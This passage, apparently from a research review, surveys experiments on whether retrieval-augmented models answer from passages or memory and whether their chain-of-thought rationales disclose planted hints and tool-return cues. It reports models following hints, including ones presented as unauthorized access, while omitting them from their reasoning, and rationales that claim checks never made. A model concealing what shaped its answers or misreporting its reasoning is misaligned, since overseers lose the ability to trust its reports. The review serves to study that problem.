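Abbas and colleagues originally reported much higher rates. Their first version edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but they counted the answer as remembered. They found the mistake when human annotators, who couldn't see the automatic labels, disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2%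 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The same mistake can occur in any experiment that swaps facts but leaves a copy of the original fact in place.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, from 5.4% to 12.6% of decided cases. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference. The test covers only answers with a number that appears in the passages, usually a date. About 70% of the ASQA answers qualified, but only 16.5% of the answers to ELI5, a benchmark of questions that call for long explanations.

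### Rejecting a false passage and ignoring a true one

A model that still answers 1894 after the date in the passages is changed to 1921 may have relied on the passages when they were true, so the test could count good judgement as evidence that a model ignores its sources. In one case that Abbas and colleagues present, the edited passages date the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, and Qwen2.5-7B answers 1037, as would a historian who had read the original passages carefully.

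Abbas and colleagues tested this by varying how far they moved each date.

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the usual setting) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The model wrote its original answer before the passages were edited, so the source of that answer can't depend on the size of the edit. Yet the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than triples as the edits get larger, which means at least part of what the test measures must be how implausible the new date is. Abbas and colleagues accept this and suggest "resistance to contradicting evidence" as a better description of what is measured. The smallest edits come closest to measuring the source of the answer, because a model is unlikely to reject a date that is off by three years unless it has memorized the right one.

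The test can also undercount answers from memory. A model might answer 1894 from memory when the passages agree, but answer 1921 once the passages are edited to give that date. The test would then wrongly attribute the original answer to the passages. Because the test can err in both directions, even the rates for the smallest edits are neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a model answers from memory in ordinary use.

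Earlier work had found that models respond very differently to true and false passages. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, a single document that contradicted the answer they gave without it. The models kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases when it was wrong and the document was right, but in 21% to 59% of cases when it was right and the document was wrong. Confidence partly explains this difference, because a model is probably less sure of a wrong answer, and the paper found that models follow the document more often when they are less confident in their own answer.

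One example, about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, shows how a model can use memory and a document together. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, but the correct answer was 30. It answered 30 when given a document with that figure, and 45 when the document was altered to give 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20. The 45 came from the document, but the model seems to have compared it with what it had in memory before using it, so asking which of the two the answer came from is too simple here.

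*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that models rarely keep a remembered answer when a real document contradicts it, although they often did in earlier experiments with invented contradictions. A model's success with the documents still depended on what it knew beforehand.

Some models flag the false fact in their answers. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year and cited two passages, but added that the dates "seem unusually high" and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues found 140 answers, a quarter of this model's records, that reported both the passages' value and the model's own and objected to the source. They found five such answers from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen2.5-7B.

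Answers that state the edited value while objecting to it are hard to classify. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages because they state the edited value. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate of remembered answers from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a later round of human checks on 120 items, the majority of annotators disagreed with the automatic label on 20. In 15 of those, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators thought the answer came from memory. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either label because it shows both what the passage states and what the model remembers. But models object only when their memory conflicts with the passages, and ordinarily the two agree.

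Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, companies, numbers and dates with invented ones, both in the text and in the questions about it. Rules kept each story consistent. For example, the dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties. This avoided conflict between the passage and what a model learned in training, because the passage made no false claims about a familiar subject and the model had no remembered answer to use instead.

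Nine recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all did significantly worse on reasoning questions about the fictitious texts when the answer depended on the replaced details. The accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS fell by 7.0 points on these questions and by the same amount on questions whose answers the text states outright. But when the models failed on a fictitious text, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity evidently helps a model read a passage even when it doesn't supply the answer, although invented names may also be harder to process. The value-swapping test can't detect this help from memory. A model that needed both the passage and its background knowledge would still adopt the edited value, so it would look as if it had used the passage alone.

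### Why checks for support failed

Abbas and colleagues also looked for ways to identify remembered answers without editing the passages each time. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen remembered claim as more likely to be remembered than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. AUROC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

Four natural language inference classifiers applied to the six models averaged 0.53, no better than guessing. Even a perfect classifier would fail in ordinary use, as the Berlin example showed, but that does not explain the result here, because the edits had removed the remembered value from the passages.

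For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. A good classifier would have separated the two groups easily, so the failure in the experiment reflects weak classifiers. The main one gave remembered claims a slightly higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21), probably because it responded to the shared subject and overlooked the one number that differed. It may also have favoured the remembered claims because they are true, since its training could make "1967" look wrong as the year of the first iPhone.

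### What attribution scores measure

The same comparison covered ten methods, most of them designed to measure how much the input influences an output.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| The same, averaged over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages, or of keeping only one | 0.59 to 0.67 |
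| Whether a passage supports the claim, or which source the model's probabilities favour | 0.46 to 0.51 |

A common approach in the third row is to leave out one passage at a time. The influence of passage d_j on a claim c is

log p(c | q, D) − log p(c | q, D without d_j),

where q is the question and D is the full set of passages. If two passages both give 1894, removing either one hardly changes the probability of 1894, so both get a low score even if the model read the year in one of them. A model that knows the year can also make up for a missing passage. Abbas and colleagues point out that deletion withdraws support for an answer, while their edits force a choice between two answers. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that removes many random combinations of text, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below simple deletion.

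The best methods compare the model's prediction at one position with and without the passages. One version uses entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H(x | q, s) − H(x | q, D, s)

Here x is the token where the disputed value begins and s is the part of the answer before it. Suppose the answer so far is "Tower Bridge opened in". If the model learned the year in training, it predicts the next token with fairly high confidence even without the passages, so adding them makes little difference. Adding them raises its confidence much more if it did not learn the year. A small difference therefore suggests that the model produced the year from memory. Averaging over the whole sentence makes the difference harder to detect, because only one or two of about a dozen tokens belong to the date.

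The comparison depends on running the model without its passages. When Abbas and colleagues used only probabilities computed with the passages present, the scores were no better than chance for five of the six models. With the passage in the input, the model assigns about the same probability to a year it could already produce without the passage as to one it gets only from the passage.

Even the best signal mainly detects whether the model knew the answer. Knowing the answer and relying on memory are correlated in this data, because a model can keep the true value after the passage is edited only if it knows that value. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65 among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided, where it is most important to tell whether the answer came from memory or from the passage.

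Nor is the signal accurate enough to label citations for readers. Abbas and colleagues worked out when flagging an answer as remembered does more good than harm. If missing a remembered answer is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging pays only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds

1 / (1 + c).

If a false flag and a missed case are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct, and the highest share on any model was 45%. If a missed case is five times as bad as a false flag, only more than one in six flags must be correct, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors for Qwen2.5-14B by 46%. Whether to use such a detector therefore depends on how much harm a false claim about a source would do.

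### Removing and replacing evidence

Removing a passage avoids one difficulty with false facts, which is that the model may reject them. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) used questions that require combining facts from several articles. The model received five passages and had to return an answer, a confidence level, a one-sentence reason and a list of the passages it had relied on. They then removed one passage, replaced it with a related one that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model had listed and that the dataset marks as necessary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

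| | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

When a single passage was removed, Qwen-3 8B lost about half of its correct answers on HotpotQA. This is stronger evidence that a model depends on retrieved text than rejecting a false date is that it relies on memory, because the experiment used true passages and tested the effect of removing one. The remaining correct answers could have come from the other passages, memory or guessing. In a separate run with no passages, Qwen-3 8B still answered 22% of the questions correctly.

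This experiment used the passages most likely to matter, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to every passage a model lists. Duplicating a passage left Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged but slightly altered which passages it listed as used. The copy added no information, so such a list can change even when the available evidence stays the same.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss evidence that the model did use. In 51 questions where the search had found at least two supporting passages, Jain and Vedam removed each separately and then both together. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 fell by 0.205 and 0.186 for the single removals and by 0.493 for the joint one. In seven of the 51 questions, only the joint removal lowered F1. One of these questions asked the model to identify a book series. The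 model answered correctly with either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, but named a different series when it had neither.

Most of the gap between single and joint removal arose because different questions depended on different passages, and removing both always included the important one. On average, removing both did only 0.046 more damage than removing whichever passage mattered more for that question.

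A drop in accuracy also doesn't show what the missing passage had contributed. Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to changes in the prompt, since removing a passage also shortens the input and shifts the model's attention. Their instructions, which tell the model to answer using only the passages, make the results harder still to interpret. When they removed the article on Brown County, Kansas, from a question about the county's population, Qwen-3 8B's answer changed from 9,984 to "Unknown". The figure probably came from the article, since the model is unlikely to have memorized the population of a small county. But a model that had memorized a fact might also output "Unknown" after losing the passage that allowed it to state the fact. The passage would then have been a cause of the original answer, even though the fact came from the model's memory.

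## Experiments that check whether the rationale reports a known influence

Altering a passage can show that it affected the answer, but not whether the rationale gives a true account of that effect. To test the account, researchers plant an influence themselves and then look for it in the reasoning. The usual procedure has four steps:

- Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
- Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
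- Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
- Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

If adding hints to 200 questions changes 50 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 20 of those 50, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, because the researchers have no evidence that the hint influenced those answers.

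Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers to reasoning problems, but the explanations rarely mentioned them.

A low disclosure rate shows that rationales are incomplete in Barez and colleagues' sense, because they leave out a critical cause. It doesn't show that they are incomplete in Jia and colleagues' sense, because a rationale that argues for option B can contain all the information about the answer without mentioning the professor. A high rate is evidence only about the influence that the experimenter planted.

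The rate also leaves open whether the written reasoning caused the answer, since the model may have settled on B before it started writing.

### What reasoning models disclose

In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or made-up metadata that contained an answer. Others gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, and let the model choose whether to use it. Across all hint types, Claude disclosed the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For the unauthorized-access hints, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

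Anthropic then tested whether reinforcement learning would raise disclosure. The researchers reasoned that a model that needs its chain of thought to solve hard problems should put more of its real reasoning there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, with rewards based on the outcome. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on one benchmark and 41% on another. It levelled off at 28% on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and 20% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

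Another experiment rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it disclosed them less than 2% of the time. In one example, the hint gives fish as the option that increases cancer risk, and the model argues at length for that answer without mentioning the hint. Training also rewards search agents such as Search-R1 only for the final answer, so they have no more incentive than this model to disclose what shaped it.

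Many of the newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders cannot run this test on the full text. Research on newer models has therefore relied heavily on open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *Lie to Me* covers 12 of them from nine developers, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Five kinds of written hint made these models switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

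DeepSeek R1 was among the 12 models and scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study, so these results don't show that models have become much more open about what influences their answers since 2025. *Lie to Me* gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

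A user who sees only the final answer will also miss most of the disclosures. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Lie to Me* suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but a final answer is usually a short summary and may omit the hint along with most of the reasoning. InstructRAG has no separate trace, so its visible rationale is the only place where it could report an influence.

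Closed models can also differ widely in how often they mention a hint on the same task. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), wrong hints lowered accuracy on medical questions by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude referred to the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

### Three judges for the same transcripts

How often reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases. The second accepted every match from that search and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every case by whether the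 reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

The gap was much larger for some hints than for others.

| What the hint claimed | Word search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
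| The automatic grader expects this letter | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, Young measured how far the two classifiers agreed beyond chance, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the first method and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds an acknowledgment. They agreed on 56.5% of cases but would agree on 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06. In 883 cases the first method found an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reverse happened in only two.

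In most of these 883 cases, the reasoning probably mentions the professor but presents the answer as the model's own work. For example, a model might write that the professor favours B, work through the options, and conclude that B is right. A reader would learn that the prompt contained an opinion, but the model's claim to have reached B independently is misleading, because it gave a different answer without the hint.

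The choice of classifier can change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the word search and panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Neither method was checked against human labels, so the data can't show which is more accurate. Comparing two conditions under the same classifier is safer than relying on a rate from a single study, though the classifier's errors may also differ between the conditions.

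### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and their wording might provoke unusual behaviour. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unreported influences in ordinary questions instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

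In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this second answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument is coherent by itself, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the contradiction.

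Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question with lower accuracy was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

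In the latest revision, published in 2026, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models had far lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended thinking. Earlier versions reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed additional ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the data is still ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could explain the lowest rates.

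Claude's rate was also as low as 0.04% partly because the model often didn't commit to an answer. With the small thinking budget, it left at least one of its ten answers undecided for 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the model contradicted itself slightly more often, sometimes because it invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give.

Without a planted hint, it is harder to know what caused a contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models are biased towards "yes" or "no" for a type of question and then build an argument to fit. But the wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, and each rationale might still reflect how the model reached that answer. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film, but the same type of argument.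 Differences in recall could explain many of those pairs, but not the 18% in which the model used the same facts and changed the argument.

Retrieved passages would probably reduce the first kind of contradiction, because a model given both release dates is less likely to vary them. They would reduce the second kind less, because a model can still give either of two arguments when the facts are fixed.

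### The same text in a message and in a tool return

In the hint experiments, the cue is usually in the user's message, but search agents such as Search-R1 receive their passages in tool returns, the results of calls such as a search. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location affects what the reasoning reports.

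The cues reveal a user's preferences. In one scenario, the user wants to speak at a town hall in Greene County, Ohio, about a grant to resettle 200 Afghan refugees, and asks which arguments to mention. The cue shows that the user is liberal or conservative. It can be an explicit, short summary of the user's views, or implicit evidence from which the model has to infer them, such as old messages about volunteering with refugees. It can appear in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which in this scenario fetches notable past messages.

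The dataset combines these options systematically. There are 100 scenarios, 20 for each of five kinds of preference, covering politics, ethics, egalitarianism, scepticism and expertise. Each scenario comes with two opposite preferences, five sources (a profile, emails, Slack messages, notes and browsing history) and five ways of delivering the cue:

100 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 5,000

Another 100 samples without a cue bring the total to 5,100. Two of the five delivery methods are explicit user messages, one in plain prose and one with tags that make it look like a retrieved record. The summary and the raw material are each worded the same in the user's message as in the tool return. Gema and colleagues write the tool call into the transcript in advance, so the model doesn't decide whether to make it.

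The experiment covered 15 open-weight models from eight families, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, seeing only one at a time. The results include an answer only if it took a stance and the same model had not taken one when it had no cue. This makes coincidental agreement with the cue less likely but doesn't rule it out.

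Mentioning the preference was not enough to count as disclosure. The reasoning had to state a decision to act on it, as when GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it "Will incorporate user's progressive stance". Gema and colleagues combine two rates:

- **Cue-following rate (CFR):** the share of all answers with a cue that follow the preference.
- **Verbalized commitment rate (VCR):** among the answers that follow the preference, the share whose reasoning records the decision to do so.

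The share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is the unverbalized adoption rate (UAR):

UAR = CFR(1 − VCR)

Suppose a model gives 200 answers with the cue in the user's message. If 110 follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 88 of those, CFR is 0.55 and VCR is 0.80. UAR is then 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 22 answers. With the same text in a tool return, suppose 90 of 200 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 45 of those. CFR is then 0.45, VCR is 0.50 and UAR is 0.225, or 45 answers. The cue influences fewer answers in the tool return, but about twice as many answers are influenced without the reasoning recording it.

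These numbers are invented, but the direction matches the results. On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool return, whether explicit or implicit. With both kinds of cue combined, the difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. UAR was also higher for tool returns on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. The OLMo models show why both measures are necessary. They rarely recorded a decision based on a tool return, but they also rarely followed cues from tool returns, so their UAR stayed low.

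All 15 models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The source made a large difference for Qwen 3.5-9B. The table gives its VCR for cues in tool returns.

| Source | Summary of the preference | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Browsing history | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Notes | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Emails | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Slack messages | 0.11 | 0.15 |

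When the same cues appeared in the user's message, this model's VCR was between 0.83 and 0.97 for every source. Its reasoning was therefore least informative about the material most like an ordinary retrieved document.

When Gema and colleagues showed 11 of the models just the cue, each identified the preference more than 80% of the time, so difficulty in reading the cues doesn't seem to explain the results. Formatting doesn't explain them either, because tool returns still had the higher UAR on 14 models when compared with a user message that looked like a retrieved record. The results might arise because training teaches models to treat tool results as less important, or because models tend to report what users say more readily than what tools return. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also implies that results from search agents may not carry over to InstructRAG,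 which puts its documents in the prompt with the question.

As a remedy, Gema and colleagues tried instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, as many RAG prompts do. The instruction narrowed the gap in UAR between user messages and tool returns on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence became more common for user messages. Unrecorded influence from tool returns became less common on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models.

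Higher reasoning effort raised VCR in some models. For explicit cues in the user's message, GPT-OSS-120B's VCR rose from 0.15 at low effort to 0.82 at high effort, though a longer text also gives the judge more chances to find a matching phrase. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no similar improvement.

These results depend less on the choice of judge than the results for the professor's hint do. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more recorded decisions for every model and ranked some models differently, but the main findings held. But both judges followed the same instructions, so they could share a bias about how models phrase references to tool results.

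### Leaving something out and giving a false account

Zaman and Srivastava's objection that an omission may be mere incompleteness applies to most of these experiments. They tested it by sampling many answers to the same question. If a model leaves out a hint only because its explanation is selective, they argue, some of its other explanations should include it. For a question with n answers that followed the hint, c of which disclosed it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers discloses it is

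1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten answers, two of which disclose the hint, a sample of three includes a disclosure 53% of the time.

For the professor's hint, the chance that at least one answer disclosed it reached almost 90% for the small model Gemma-3-4B with 16 answers. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and it barely rose for any of the three when the hint was in metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as a sign of incompleteness, though they accept that the measure can't establish this for an individual question. But a model with a fixed 13% chance of disclosing the hint in each answer would also reach 89% after 16 answers, and a model with almost no chance would produce a flat curve. Only 36% of the disclosures their judge reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. Users also normally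 see only one rationale.

Some rationales also misdescribe the answer that follows. In the refugee scenario, GPT-OSS-120B received old messages that showed sympathy for refugees and wrote "We should be balanced" in its reasoning, but then made a one-sided case for accepting the grant. When it received a conservative user's messages, it again called for neutrality in its reasoning, but its answer stressed the costs. In the first case, it also proposed evidence from Cleveland in its reasoning without crediting the retrieved message that mentioned the city. The model may have known about Cleveland anyway, but retrieved text could shape an answer through the reasoning in this way and still go unreported.

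Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. The model tried one set of numbers for the exponent 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all higher exponents. Its final answer was correct, but its text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. A model could similarly write that it compared all five documents after using only one.

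*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the input and asking the model again. It reports some cases between omission and falsehood, in which the reasoning gives no wrong cause but leaves out so much that a reader couldn't predict what the model would do.

### From hints to passages

The low rate at which models disclose hints is a poor guide to how often a rationale will mention a passage that influenced it. Hints such as a preference or a professor's opinion are a different kind of influence from a factual passage. A model may have learned that it should not rely on a leaked answer key, or that it need not say that it is adapting to a user. But a RAG system is supposed to use its passages, and training like InstructRAG's teaches the model to name them.

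Abbas and colleagues' value-swapping test provides a rough disclosure rate for passages, although they designed it for another purpose. In the four larger models, more than nine in ten of the answers that followed an altered passage included a citation, well above most of the rates for hints. But the answers that the test attributed to memory included a citation about as often. A high disclosure rate is informative only if the model mentions a source less often when it had no influence.

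Hint experiments don't measure that second rate, because they include only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They can detect a rationale that leaves out a real influence, but not one that credits a source that played no part, as in the Berlin example. Crediting an uninvolved source is the more likely error for a model that has learned to explain every answer from its documents.

The results for hints apply more directly to influences that a rationale isn't expected to mention. For instance, a rationale might correctly cite document 2 for a fact about refugees but not mention that the user's old emails led the model to choose that fact over others. Checking each statement against its source would not reveal this omission, since every statement could be well supported.

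The method could also test rationales over passages directly. An experimenter could change the year Tower Bridge opened in one of the documents, keep the cases where the answer changes to match, and check whether the rationale names that document. For comparison, the experimenter would also need to measure how often the rationale credits documents that mention the bridge but don't affect the answer. None of these studies has run this test with a model trained on its own rationales.

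## Experiments that edit or remove the rationale

If a model's answer depends on its rationale, changing the rationale should change the answer. To test this, researchers cut or rewrite the rationale, keep the question and passages unchanged, and have the model complete its response.

Nobody appears to have edited or removed the rationales of InstructRAG, or of another model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on rationales over passages, to test whether its answers change. The closest work is *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025), which presents a method for training models to respond to edits of their reasoning. In its pilot on Natural Questions, the model reads five retrieved passages and cites evidence before answering. The F1 score for its citations rose from 0.31 to 0.47, but a model trained to respond to edits can't show how a model without that training would behave. The rest of the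 evidence comes from models that researchers only prompted to explain themselves, or that learned to reason about problems without passages.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed tests that later studies still adapt. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model wrote a rationale, about four sentences long on average, and then received a separate request for its final answer. They changed the rationale in four ways:

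- **Early answering:** They cut the rationale off after each sentence, or removed it entirely, and asked for the answer.
- **Inserted mistakes:** They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.
- **Paraphrase:** A language model reworded the opening without seeing the question, and the original model wrote the rest.
- **Filler text:** They replaced the whole rationale with rows of dots.

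Paraphrasing the rationale hardly affected accuracy, so its exact wording did not seem to carry useful information beyond its meaning. Replacing the rationale with dots gave no improvement over answering straight away, which suggests that the extra computation alone did not help.

The effects of shortening rationales and adding mistakes to them varied widely between benchmarks. To measure the effect of shortening, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full rationale against the share of the rationale kept, then measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if no cut changes the answer. If agreement rose steadily from 60% with no rationale to 100% with all of it, the area would be 0.2. They scored the effect of added mistakes the same way.

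| Benchmark | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes | Accuracy without a rationale | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

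The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions.

In one AQuA question, 30% of a population owns a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that has at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was closer. The question still contained the correct figure of 24%, just as a prompt would still contain a retrieved passage, but the model used the altered figure from its reasoning.

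The gain in accuracy from a rationale was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, the rationale raised accuracy by only one point, yet AQuA was the only benchmark where the answers depended on the rationale more. InstructRAG's higher benchmark scores therefore don't show that its answers depend on its rationales.

On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on the written reasoning when it can already predict the answer confidently.

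### Where a cut would have to fall

These tests are harder to apply to InstructRAG because it doesn't put its answer in a separate field. In the Tower Bridge example, the first sentence of the rationale already states that the bridge "crosses the Thames", so cutting the rationale after any sentence would leave the answer there for the model to repeat. Lanham and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because their model almost always stated its answer in its last steps, so they avoided paraphrasing whole rationales.

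An experimenter would have to cut the rationale before the first "Thames", leaving "Document 2 is useful because it states that Tower Bridge in London crosses the". If the model then wrote "Thames", it could have read the name in document 2 or remembered it. That leaves hardly any reasoning to test. A question that combines two facts requires more reasoning. If the question is where the director of *Ronnie Rocket* was born, the experimenter could delete the step that names David Lynch and see whether the model still answers Missoula.

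Models like Llama write from left to right, so text after an answer can't have caused it. (Diffusion models such as Dream-7B are an exception.) The sentence that dismisses documents 1 and 3 comes after "Thames", so it can't be why the model first wrote that name, even though it reads like part of the comparison that led to it. Text before the answer could have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

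Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that explanations written before an answer help a reader predict the model more than explanations written after it. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other. Reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Telling GPT-5-mini which sentence had most influenced the answer, as measured by a separate method that altered the input, raised it by 10 to 17 points.

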